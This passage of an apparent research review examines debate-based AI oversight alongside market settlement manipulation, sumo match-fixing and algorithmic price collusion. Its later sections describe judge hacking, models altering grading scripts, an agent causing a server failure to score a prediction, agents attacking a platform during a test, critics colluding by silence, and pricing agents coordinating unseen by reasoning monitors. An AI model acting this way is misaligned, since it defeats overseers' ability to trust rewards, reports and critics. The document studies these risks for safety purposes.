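Best-of-*N* selection probably understates the need for a critic that learns. It chooses separately for each question among answers that the model already writes, so it can't build up a trick that works everywhere. Training can, as Kenton and colleagues' experiment with imaginary judges showed. When they trained on only a fifth of their problems, the solver learned to convince the judge even faster, and this skill carried over to new problems better than its mathematics did. They suggest that a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on many questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A fixed critic might therefore be good enough until the solver finds a trick that the critic can't learn to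 answer. But their evidence against fixed critics comes from preliminary runs that they describe in a single sentence, so the question is still open.

### From equilibrium to learned behaviour

The theorems about debate apply to players at or very near an equilibrium, but they don't prove that training will reach that point. Models can stop improving while better strategies remain, as the red-team attackers did when they kept to one tactic.

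To test whether their players had settled, Kenton and colleagues matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic stopped improving after roughly a quarter of training and the solver after about 40%, with no sign of cycling. This apparent stability isn't the equilibrium described in the theory. The critic still quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and the word limit ruled out long critiques that would have won more votes. Kenton and colleagues note that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, yet their experiment worked only after they had limited how one side could try.

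Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*. In this kind of debate, an estimator gives probabilities for a prover's subclaims. The claims under debate were answers to questions about short stories. They trained the estimator at every iteration to reduce the squared difference between its probability and the truth, as judged by a stronger model. They trained the prover at every fifth iteration, rewarding it for choosing subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

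Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear trend, and its errors fluctuated widely. In a published transcript, nearly all of its probabilities were close to 50%, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The prover's average reward was mostly negative.

Guan and Hou conclude that the players settled into degenerate strategies because the game's incentives don't match the way models learn. Their measurements support a more modest conclusion. The prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, so it can't have learned to exploit the estimator, or learned much at all. The experiment therefore doesn't show what strategies the game would produce if the prover did learn to play it.

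The experiment's small scale could easily explain this. Most of the work used a model with 1 billion parameters and at most 100 iterations, which gives the prover about 20 updates. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, but the largest run lasted only 120 iterations and took four days. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. They also trained the estimator only to be accurate, whereas in the theoretical game it loses whatever the prover wins.

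Their results do show that the theory assumes some difficult skills. The prover has to split a claim into parts that bear on it, and the estimator has to assign sensible probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Guan and Hou suggest first training the estimator on a fixed set of well-formed subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, and only then letting the prover and estimator compete. That would require subclaims with known answers, which are easy to get for short stories but much harder to get for the questions people need help with.

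## When the measure that settles the contest can be moved

Known answers help only if the players can't change what counts as the answer, and in most of the markets described so far, they couldn't. But a trader who can influence settlement (the rule and the data that decide who gets paid) can make the false side win, and the traders who bet against it then lose despite being right. Better-informed opponents would have lost more, because they would have bet more.

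### Price, outcome and settlement

Suppose a company runs a prediction market on whether a project will meet its deadline. A trader who wants managers to keep funding the project could bet on success to raise the price and make success look more likely, but other traders can profit by correcting the price. A trader who works on the project could bet on failure and then work slowly, which changes the outcome. A third trader might persuade whoever records the completion date to enter a false one, which changes the settlement without affecting the project.

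Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed the second case. In their model, traders who bet on the project's success can spend effort to raise its odds, and those who bet against it can spend effort to lower them. Some of this effort cancels out and is wasted, but one side usually has more effect.

For example, suppose two equally cautious traders put the chance of success at 40% and 20%. An effort that raises the first trader's estimate by 5 points, to 45%, would lower the second trader's by only 3 points, to 17%, if it were made in the opposite direction. The optimist therefore has more to gain and tries harder, so the market makes success more likely. If both traders think success is likely, the pessimist tries harder and the market makes failure more likely.

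Settlement manipulation is an old problem in futures markets. Many futures contracts settle in cash: the seller pays an amount based on the asset's market price instead of delivering the asset. Kumar and Seppi (1990) showed that a trader with no private information can profit by taking a position in such a contract and then trading the asset to move that price. As more manipulators compete, their profits fall to zero, but they still affect how easily everyone else can trade. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2019) found that such manipulation can even leave all traders worse off.

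Regulated exchanges have the problem too. *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) reports that India's securities regulator identified a case of alleged manipulation in September 2012 involving the settlement price of futures on individual shares.

### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

The most detailed evidence comes from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), which studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period at or above its starting price, and nothing otherwise. A new contract opens every five minutes, day and night. When the contract launched in February 2026, it settled on Bitcoin's price at a single instant. That price came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges, but it stayed very close to the price on Binance, the largest of them.

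Although the Bitcoin market is much larger than the market for these contracts, a manipulator only has to move Bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes. In a typical five minutes, people traded about 105,000 contracts, each worth at most $1, and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance alone. But Bitcoin's median price change over five minutes was less than 0.07%, so a tiny movement could often reverse the result.

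After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of the five minutes rose by about 50% relative to the rest. The increase was nearly four times as large when the contract was still close to even odds and a push was most likely to matter. Within ten seconds of settlement, about a quarter of the price movement reversed after the close contests and a tenth after the others, whereas a movement caused by real news would have lasted.

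To find the contracts where manipulation was most likely, Dai and colleagues compared the imbalance in the final ten seconds with a typical ten-second imbalance earlier in the same contract. They classed the top tenth as manipulated. In these 1,613 contracts, the final imbalance was at least 16 times the typical one. Many fell overnight or at weekends, when it takes less money to move Bitcoin's price.

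When a push went against a side that the market had rated at 90% or more ten seconds before the close, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal contracts. Suppose a trader buys 20,000 contracts on the unlikely side at 5 cents each, for a total of $1,000. With a 1% chance of winning, they are worth $200 on average. If the trader loses $2,000 on Bitcoin by making the push but raises the chance to 34%, the contracts are worth $6,800 on average, and the average profit is $3,800. These costs are invented, but they show why losing money on the push may not deter a trader.

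### Why other traders didn't stop it

Bitcoin traders corrected the price only after the contract had paid out, and no later trade could undo the payout. In the Iowa election market, by contrast, traders had hours to respond to a false price, and the contracts still settled on the election result.

Market makers, the traders who continually offer to buy and sell, had no reason to defend the contract either. On Binance, they can trade at little risk with someone who pushes the price without any special information. Market makers there placed more orders near the current price at the end of close contests, which made pushes less effective but didn't prevent them. On Polymarket, market makers risked selling a contract to someone who was about to make it win, so they pulled back. Relative to earlier in the same five minutes, the orders they left near the current price in the final seconds of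 close contests were about 64% smaller than in other contracts.

Ordinary bettors were left to pay. They lost $7.6 million in the manipulated contracts, while market makers lost only $0.6 million.

Dai and colleagues also model how an ordinary bettor can lose without misjudging anything. Suppose someone buys a contract that pays if Bitcoin rises, and an early sale pushes Bitcoin's price down. Normally, a late purchase might signal good news and would bring the price back up. But if the Bitcoin market maker suspects that the buyer is only trying to win a bet, the purchase moves the price less and the contract is more likely to lose. In the paper's numerical example, the bettor still pays 50 cents but wins only 47% of the time. The model also predicts that the contract's market maker will gain from this, but that part fits the data less well, because market makers lost a little on manipulated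 contracts.

A rival could buy the other side of the contract and push Bitcoin's price the opposite way. That would be a kind of opposition, but the result would depend on who was willing to spend more in the final seconds.

### How strong the evidence is

Dai and colleagues labeled a wallet a manipulator if it took part in at least five manipulated contracts and made at least $2,000 on them overall. The label is an inference, because nobody observed the traders' intentions. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. They made $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts and roughly broke even on the rest.

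This rule will include some traders who were merely lucky. They would also seem to have a special advantage in the manipulated contracts, because the rule selects traders who profited there and not elsewhere. The amount transferred is also uncertain. In July, CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reported that the estimate in an earlier version of the paper was about $1.28 million, also from around 16,000 contracts over two months.

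The 34% figure may also include upsets that followed real news, since a large order against the favourite will move the price whatever the reason for it. The reversals and their concentration in close contests are better evidence of manipulation.

Hedging is the main innocent explanation. A market maker who has sold many contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises could buy Bitcoin to offset the risk, which could push up the price without any intent to manipulate it. Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so there is almost nothing to hedge, yet late moves in Bitcoin's price overturned about 100 such contracts. Second, market makers built up their positions gradually, while the Bitcoin trades came in a burst at the end.

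The first argument is stronger. In close contests, the need to hedge grows rapidly towards the end because each small change in Bitcoin's price matters more as time runs out, so some of the late trading may have been hedging.

### A longer contract and an averaged price

Polymarket had already launched a fifteen-minute version of the contract in October 2025, with the same settlement rule. It was the most heavily traded contract of its kind until the five-minute one appeared, so manipulators had plenty to gain. But the late imbalance on Binance rose by only about 7% when the fifteen-minute contract settled, and the price didn't reverse afterwards. Traders may behave differently on the quarter hour anyway, so Dai and colleagues allowed for this by making the same comparison with data from the months before the launch.

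Their model explains why more time should help. Each Bitcoin order moves the price up or down a step, and a push matters only if the price ends up near its starting point. If each order has a 30% chance of coming from someone who knows Bitcoin's true value, then after an even number *n* of orders the chance of a balanced result is

(number of ways to arrange *n*/2 purchases and *n*/2 sales) × ((1 − 0.3²)/4)^(*n*/2).

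This is 46% after two orders, 15% after ten and 7% after twenty. A manipulator can still push, but it's seldom worth the cost.

Extra time probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two contracts. If Bitcoin's price moves roughly at random, tripling the time makes a close finish only about 1.7 times rarer, but the effect on trading was about seven times smaller. The fifteen-minute data also come from an earlier period, when fewer people may have known the trick.

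The second remedy gives a cleaner comparison, because Polymarket changed the rule for the five-minute contract itself. On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the research, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price. From 14 August, the average covered the final 60 seconds. A push that raises the price by 0.03% for ten seconds now raises the settlement price by only 0.005%. A manipulator could try to hold the price up for the whole minute, but other traders would have time to sell before settlement and push it back down.

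The table shows how often the less likely side won. The first pair of results covers February to April, under the old rule, and the second covers August to October, under the 60-second average. "Pushed" means that a large late push favoured the less likely side. Dai and colleagues measured the favourite's price ten seconds before the close under the old rule and 60 seconds before it under the new one.

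| Favourite's price | Old rule, normal | Old rule, pushed | Average, normal | Average, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41.4% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70 cents | 29.1% | 68.3% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80 cents | 17.7% | 54.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90 cents | 8.7% | 54.4% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90 cents or more | 1.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Late pushes no longer helped the side they favoured. The extra trading in close contests disappeared, and so did the reversals.

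The profits almost disappeared as well. Using the same rule as before, Dai and colleagues identified 921 wallets from the 79 days before the change. These wallets had made $7.4 million on manipulated contracts. In an equally long period under the 60-second average, they made $8,000 on such contracts.

Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since traders picked for their luck don't usually stay lucky. Another test in the paper gives a rough idea of how much. Dai and colleagues checked whether manipulators were now spreading their pushes over the full minute by applying the same profit rule to contracts with unusually large imbalances over that minute. The rule picked out 184 wallets, which had made $1.1 million on those contracts. These wallets were just as successful in other contracts, so they were probably skilled or lucky traders and not manipulators. If the rule finds about $1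 million of profit where there is little sign of manipulation, luck and ordinary skill can account for only a small part of the $7.4 million.

Only 323 of the 921 wallets were still trading after the change, and some owners may have opened new ones. But if the owners had kept manipulating the price successfully, late pushes would still have changed the results.

Averaging also leaves less to hedge in the final ten seconds, because most of the settlement price is already fixed by then, so hedging could still explain some of the earlier trading. The change shows that the settlement rule was causing the late pushes, whatever the traders' motives.

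### What this means for Hanson and Oprea's result

Dai and colleagues present their findings as the opposite of Hanson and Oprea's claim that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. That comparison is fair for contracts that settle on a price the traders can move. But Hanson and Oprea assumed that the contract pays according to a value the manipulator can't change, which is why the manipulator loses money to informed traders. The Bitcoin results show how much their argument depends on that assumption, but not that it fails for a contract on an election, where buying contracts doesn't change the vote count.

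The two models also differ in how informed traders can respond to a manipulator. In Hanson and Oprea's model, they can do more research when the manipulator makes it profitable. In Dai and colleagues' model, the informed trader already knows Bitcoin's true value and can trade only one unit at a time. A manipulator who enters also replaces the informed trader in the final round, which makes the price less accurate even if the manipulator then does nothing. Some loss of accuracy is therefore built into the model.

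### Voters with money on the answer

A price feed can settle a Bitcoin contract, but many questions need someone to interpret the evidence. On its international platform, Polymarket leaves disputed cases to UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency vote on the answer. Someone first proposes a result and puts down a deposit, and the result stands if nobody challenges it. After two challenges, the question goes to a vote, with one vote per token. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners.

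In *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Devor (2026) describes a contract on whether President Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. People had traded about $12 million of it. Trump told reporters that they had spoken about the war in Iran, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation that month. When a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced support for "Yes", the price of "Yes" rose as high as 96.5 cents. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the contract settled as "No".

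Two of the voters held contracts that would pay if the answer was "No", and both voted "No". Devor also examined a random sample of 50 disputed contracts. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the result, and these voters always voted in line with their bets. The pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that money changed their votes, because someone who believes the answer is "No" will both bet and vote that way. UMA's founder told Devor that these votes had not changed any result. Polymarket said that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the past year.

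A Wall Street Journal analysis identified voters with a direct stake in the outcome of only about one dispute in five, so the extent of the problem is unclear (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). But a few people could swing a vote. The same analysis found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets (The Defiant, 2026).

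Polymarket argues that voters lose tokens for voting incorrectly, but in practice this means voting against the majority. If people with money on a false answer win the vote, the honest voters lose tokens. Even a voter with no bet has a reason to follow the expected majority, which may be why so many switched after Polymarket's statement. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders have visibly backed a wrong answer.

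*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract from March 2025, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. The vote settled the contract as "Yes", although anyone could check that no qualifying agreement existed.

Liu, Yang and colleagues argue that a vote is secure only if the people who could swing it would lose at least as much as they could gain. If a false result is worth $3 million to them and they have only $2 million in tokens at risk, they can forfeit everything and still make $1 million. Under UMA's rules, they would forfeit nothing if they won. Liu, Yang and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who puts down a deposit should be able to appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could confiscate the tokens of those who had voted for a false answer and use them to compensate the traders.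 This is an explicit safeguard, and it works only if the reviewer is honest and competent.

### When a judge or a script decides

In an AI debate, the judge's verdict determines who gets the reward, so judge hacking is a form of settlement manipulation. A debater who sways the judge can win even if its answer is wrong and its opponent has said so, just as a trader can profit by moving Bitcoin's price shortly before a contract settles. Traders may also gain a financial reason to mislead AI judges, because *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) proposes using language models to settle contracts, with people deciding the ambiguous cases.

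Many AI systems earn their reward from a grading script, such as a program that runs tests on code, instead of from a judge. If a model can alter the tests, it can pass them without solving the problem. Even a critic that clearly explains what went wrong won't help if the reward still comes from the script. If the critic can alter the script too, whichever model changes it last may win. Limiting the critic's words, which helped protect a judge, would not protect the script.

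A model could also manipulate the outcome. Suppose an AI agent earns a reward for correctly predicting whether a server will fail. If it has access to the server, it can predict a failure and then cause one. The grader would be right to mark the prediction as correct, so a better grader wouldn't solve the problem.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated AI agents that had attacked another company's platform during a cybersecurity test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), it concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

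The Bitcoin remedies suggest ways to protect a debate, although nobody has tested them in debates. A debater who speaks last can make a false claim that the opponent cannot answer, much like a trader who pushes the price in the last ten seconds. If the judge gave a probability after each of six turns and the reward depended on the average, a trick in the last turn would affect only a sixth of the reward. But early verdicts would then count as much as later ones, which is a drawback when the decisive objection comes near the end. Ending the debate at a random point would also make a last-minute trick harder to plan.

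Averaging helps only if the error is temporary. Bitcoin's price returned towards its earlier level because other traders had independent reasons to buy and sell. A judge who always favours confident answers will favour them after every turn, so the average will be as biased as the final verdict.

A designer can also avoid rewards that jump at a threshold. The Bitcoin contract paid either $1 or nothing, so a minute change in price could decide the whole payment. Suppose a judge votes eight times and a solution needs five votes to pass. The fifth vote then raises the reward from 0 to 1. If the reward is instead the share of votes, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, that vote adds only 0.125. But a model then gains from every vote it sways, even when the verdict is not in doubt.

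Manipulation may be harder to detect in AI debates than it was in the Bitcoin market. The Bitcoin price reversed after each contract settled, which revealed the manipulation. A debate normally produces no such evidence afterward. An overseer could create a similar test by having a more careful judge, who played no part in the training, review a random sample of old verdicts. If the verdicts that earned the most reward were overturned most often, that would suggest judge hacking.

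## Collusion between parties meant to oppose each other

Reviewing old verdicts can show that a debater fooled the judge, but it may miss flaws that nobody raised. An opponent might not raise a flaw because it didn't notice it, or because it gains more by staying silent. Staying silent for gain is a form of collusion, which is cooperation between parties that are meant to oppose each other.

In a single debate over a fixed reward, the two sides cannot both gain by colluding. If Alice gets 60%, Bob gets 40%, and any deal that gives one of them more gives the other less. Repeating the debate does not change this alone. Two debaters who took turns winning would each get half of the reward over time, which evenly matched debaters can expect anyway.

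Both parties can gain from a deal only if there is something extra to share. In the earlier example, where the challenger would accept between 4 and 6 to stay silent, the 2 units to share were the cost the challenger saved by not objecting. The extra could also be a payment from outside the game, or a goal that the score doesn't measure.

### Favours between wrestlers

Sumo wrestlers have colluded even though every bout has one winner and one loser. In the top divisions, a wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament, and normally rises in the rankings with eight or more wins and falls with fewer. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, estimated that the eighth win was worth about four times as much as a typical win. A wrestler who enters the last day with seven wins and seven losses therefore has much more to gain from winning than an opponent who already has eight wins.

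In results from 1989 to 2000, wrestlers in this position beat opponents with eight wins about 80% of the time, although their past records predicted slightly under half. The next time the same two wrestlers met, the one who had needed the win won only about 40% of the time, which looks more like the repayment of a favour than the result of extra effort in the first bout. The unusual results also disappeared when the press was reporting on match-fixing. In 2011, Japanese police found text messages on wrestlers' phones arranging the outcomes of bouts.

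Suppose an ordinary win is worth 1 and a badly needed one is worth 4. If a wrestler throws a bout that only the opponent badly needs to win, the wrestler loses 1 and the opponent gains 4. If the opponent later throws an ordinary bout in return, the first wrestler breaks even and the opponent is still 3 ahead. The opponent could give the first wrestler part of that gain in exchange for the favour.

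AI oversight could create the same opportunity by rewarding the two sides on different scales. For example, a solver might get a large bonus for winning five of a judge's eight votes, while its critic gets the same small reward for every vote. When the solver is one vote short of the bonus, the critic could give up a vote and lose little. The rewards in Kenton and colleagues' experiment don't create this opportunity, because each vote is worth the same to both players.

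### Paying a supervisor to stay silent

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models side payments in a firm with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The owner sees how much the worker produces but not whether the job was easy. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that it was easy, and can hide this proof but not forge it. Without the proof, the owner pays the worker as if the job were hard, so the worker has a reason to bribe the supervisor to hide it.

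Suppose a supervisor has proof that would reduce a worker's pay by 100 if the owner saw it. The worker would pay up to 100 to suppress it, so the owner has to offer the supervisor at least 100 to report it. The owner then saves nothing, unless the supervisor will accept lower basic pay in return for the chance of a reward. Supervision works better when a bribe is worth less to the supervisor than it costs the worker. If a secret favour costs the worker 100 but is worth only 60 to the supervisor, a reward of just over 60 is enough, and the owner keeps nearly 40.

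A critic's reward for exposing an error should be larger than anything the other side can offer it to stay silent. In most debate training, the solver has little to offer. But if two models review each other's code, each can approve the other's work in return for the same favour, and gives up almost nothing by doing so.

### How many rivals can keep a bargain

Firms that compete on price have a reason to collude, because they all earn more if they all charge more. But collusion is difficult because each firm can earn even more by undercutting the others.

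Suppose *n* firms sell the same product at the same cost and, at the monopoly price, equally share a total profit of Π per round, so each earns Π/*n*. A firm that undercuts the rest very slightly takes the whole Π for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, so nobody makes a profit again. Each firm values a profit in the next round at a fraction δ, called the discount factor, of the same profit now. δ is lower if the firm is impatient or the game might end.

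Keeping the bargain is worth

Π/*n* + δΠ/*n* + δ²Π/*n* + ... = Π / (*n*(1 − δ)).

Cheating is worth Π, so the bargain lasts when Π / (*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. If δ is simply the chance of another round, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. To sustain collusion, two firms then need to expect at least two rounds, and ten firms at least ten.

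The example above assumes that sellers always notice cheating. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also models two sellers who might miss a price cut. If each notices the other's cut with probability *m*, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + *m*). It rises to 0.67 when sellers notice half of all cuts, and to 0.91 when they notice a tenth.

Collusion can survive among many more than ten rivals if they meet often and see each other's prices. Dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange used to quote prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers hardly ever used odd eighths for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, a cost to investors, was therefore at least 25 cents. When newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, dealers in several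 major stocks suddenly began to use odd eighths, and the gap in some of them fell by nearly half.

The study could not prove that the dealers had colluded, but the speed of the change makes an innocent explanation less likely. Even 50 dealers would need a discount factor of only 0.98 per round to sustain collusion. A dealer who quotes prices daily and discounts the future at 5% a year has one above 0.999. Dealers were therefore patient enough to collude, and they could follow the rule "avoid odd eighths" without discussing it.

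### Two critics or ten

The formula also applies to critics if they have something to gain from silence. Suppose a solver does its critics favours worth a total of Π per round as long as they all stay silent. The first critic to expose an error earns a one-time reward of Π but ends the favours. Two critics would stay silent if their discount factor was at least 0.5, and ten only if it was at least 0.9. Doubling the reward for exposing an error raises these thresholds to 0.75 and 0.95. More critics and larger rewards both make silence harder to maintain.

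However, the formula assumes that one critic can break the bargain while the others keep it. Ten copies of one model that read the same solution might all make the same choice. If they all spoke, each would get a tenth of the reward, and if they all stayed silent, each would get a tenth of the favours. They would therefore lose nothing by staying silent, even if they cared nothing about the future. In effect they are one critic, and the threshold for *n* = 1 is zero.

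Real copies fall between these cases. They may see different parts of a problem, and models choose their words partly at random. Training can also reward one copy for departing from what the others do. But the number of critics is a poor guide to the risk of collusion unless the critics can decide separately.

### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Algorithms can learn to collude without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market, with no way to communicate. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn in each situation, both immediately and in later rounds. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, then both gradually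 returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues found the same when they varied the sellers' costs, the demand for their products and the number of sellers.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-4. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each had access to both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Prices rose further when the instructions repeated the profit goal than when they included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. With the repeated profit goal, the sellers' combined profits came close to those of a monopoly.

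The agents also wrote plans for themselves. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether these plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about retaliation was at least part of the cause of the high prices.

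Agents that can send messages may collude more openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked".

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers, using a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Their instructions set the discount factor at 0.95, at which up to 20 firms could collude under the simple formula. The last column shows the competitive price their demand formula gives for each number of sellers, assuming its other settings stay the same.

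| Sellers | Rounds before prices settled | Final price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 |
| 5 | Did not settle in 1,000 | $1.51 | $1.31 |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion failed with five sellers, whose lowest price was only 3% above the competitive level. But they compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price for five sellers is $1.31, and their lowest price was still about 15% above that. Adding sellers made it harder to agree on a price but didn't fully restore competition.

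### Whether anyone would punish a cheat

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that high prices alone don't show collusion, because sellers may charge too much when they misread the market. Prices that move together aren't proof either. In the paper's game, even sellers who think only about the current round match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut.

Tran and Yu therefore tested for punishment directly. They copied a market partway through a run, forced one seller to cut its price in the copy, and compared the rival's next move with its move in the original. The Q-learning algorithms punished forced cuts. The rival cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the seller that had cut first lost money.

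Only one of nine language models that set prices from a prompt punished a price cut. That model was GPT-5.2, tested in the set-up designed by Fish and colleagues, and only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Some of the other models set prices by rules of thumb. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, these models' prices moved closer to or further from the competitive level, although the change should make no difference to a seller with a strategy.

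The exception matters because GPT-5.2 is much more capable than the small open models that made up much of the rest. Fish and colleagues also found high prices with GPT-5.2, and with sellers that ran on different algorithms. Tran and Yu's results weaken the evidence that earlier models colluded deliberately more than they weaken the case for expecting later models to do so.

Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, learned different pricing strategies depending on the opponent it trained against. When it trained against copies of itself, its price fell from far above the monopoly level to roughly the competitive one. It learned to add a fixed amount to its costs and ignore its rival. When it trained against a seller that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but not to punish price cuts. When it trained against a seller that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts.

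Pairs of copies trained in either of the last two ways earned almost the full monopoly profit. But only the copies that had learned to match cuts made cheating unprofitable, and only in four of nine training runs. Shared weights alone did not cause collusion, probably because training rewarded each copy for its own profit. What the model learned depended on how its training opponent behaved.

### Traders that make the same mistake

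Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied Q-learning traders in a repeated version of Kyle's market with several informed traders instead of one. These traders make more money as a group if each trades less. In Tran and Yu's version, with two informed traders and a fixed price impact, a cartel trades 25% less than competing traders and earns 12.5% more. The price then reflects less of what the traders know, which removes some of the benefit of having rivals.

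When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news about the asset, prices showed whether somebody had traded too aggressively. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously and to punish any that didn't. When there was more random trading, prices no longer showed who had traded too aggressively, and the punishment stopped working. The algorithms still made more than competitive profits because of an error in how they learned.

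The profit from an aggressive strategy depends heavily on luck. After a bad loss, a Q-learning algorithm drops the strategy and rarely tries it again, so its estimate of the strategy stays too low. After a lucky win, it keeps using the strategy until the results average out. Aggressive strategies therefore tend to disappear even if they are good. All the trading algorithms make this error, and each profits because the others trade less aggressively.

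Tran and Yu reproduced this result and found that punishment did not sustain it. When they forced one trader to trade harder, it gained 23% of a round's competitive profit, and its rival did not react. Traders that cared only about the current round were even more cautious, so fear of retaliation can't explain the caution.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection to the word is reasonable, at least for the traders who were merely making the same mistake. A shared mistake does the same damage to someone who relies on the price, but keeping the traders apart, which would break up a conspiracy, would not correct it. Tran and Yu report that the error disappears if the algorithm also learns from what its other options would have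 earned.

### Long training and simple markets

Dou and colleagues' simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second, that is between about eight months and nearly 1,600 years. No firm would pay for that much trial and error in a real market, but Dou and colleagues reply that firms can train trading algorithms in simulated markets before using them.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, give another reason to doubt that older algorithms are a danger. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most pairs ended near the competitive price, although pairs without detailed information about the market typically needed around 600,000 rounds. The main exception was UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has seldom tried. Two copies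 of it kept prices near the maximum.

Neither objection works well against language models, which need no extra training to set prices. Fish and colleagues' agents took at most 300 rounds, and pairs in Keppo and colleagues' main experiment took about 195. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high even in a winner-takes-all market if they read the full price history and chose a price every round. Models that read summaries and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. So the same model can collude or compete, depending on what its user shows it and how often it acts.

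Another objection is that these markets are too simple, since real ones have more sellers, unexpected changes and regulators. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) replies that real markets also have steady demand and the same competitors year after year, which help firms collude. This is only partly convincing, because Keppo and colleagues found that realistic differences between sellers weakened collusion. Prices were 22% above the competitive level when both sellers cared about future profits, but 10% above it when one cared only about the current round.

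Telling models not to collude gives mixed results. In the paper on certification, this instruction made a small version of DeepSeek-R1 raise its average price from $1.67 to $1.90. Its profits fell, so the increase seems to have come from confusion rather than strategy. Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a similar instruction, and its price dropped from $2.31 to $1.04, just above the cost of $1.

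An overseer may not be able to detect collusion by reading the models' reasoning. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* also reports an experiment that altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive. Profits ranged from almost the competitive level to 78% of the way to the monopoly level, but another model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion between 32% and 34% throughout.

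### Repeated contact between AI overseers

These results come from markets, where sellers always gain from a higher price, but debaters have no such shared gain. A model may take part in thousands of debates during training, but it usually remembers none of the others, and its reward depends only on the current debate. It therefore cannot help an opponent in one debate in return for help in a later one, so the discount factor for collusion across debates is effectively zero.

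Tran and Yu's training runs support this. Their model learned to match a cheating rival's price cuts when the reward for each price included profits from later rounds. When the reward covered only the current round, it learned to charge a fixed mark-up regardless of the rival's prices.

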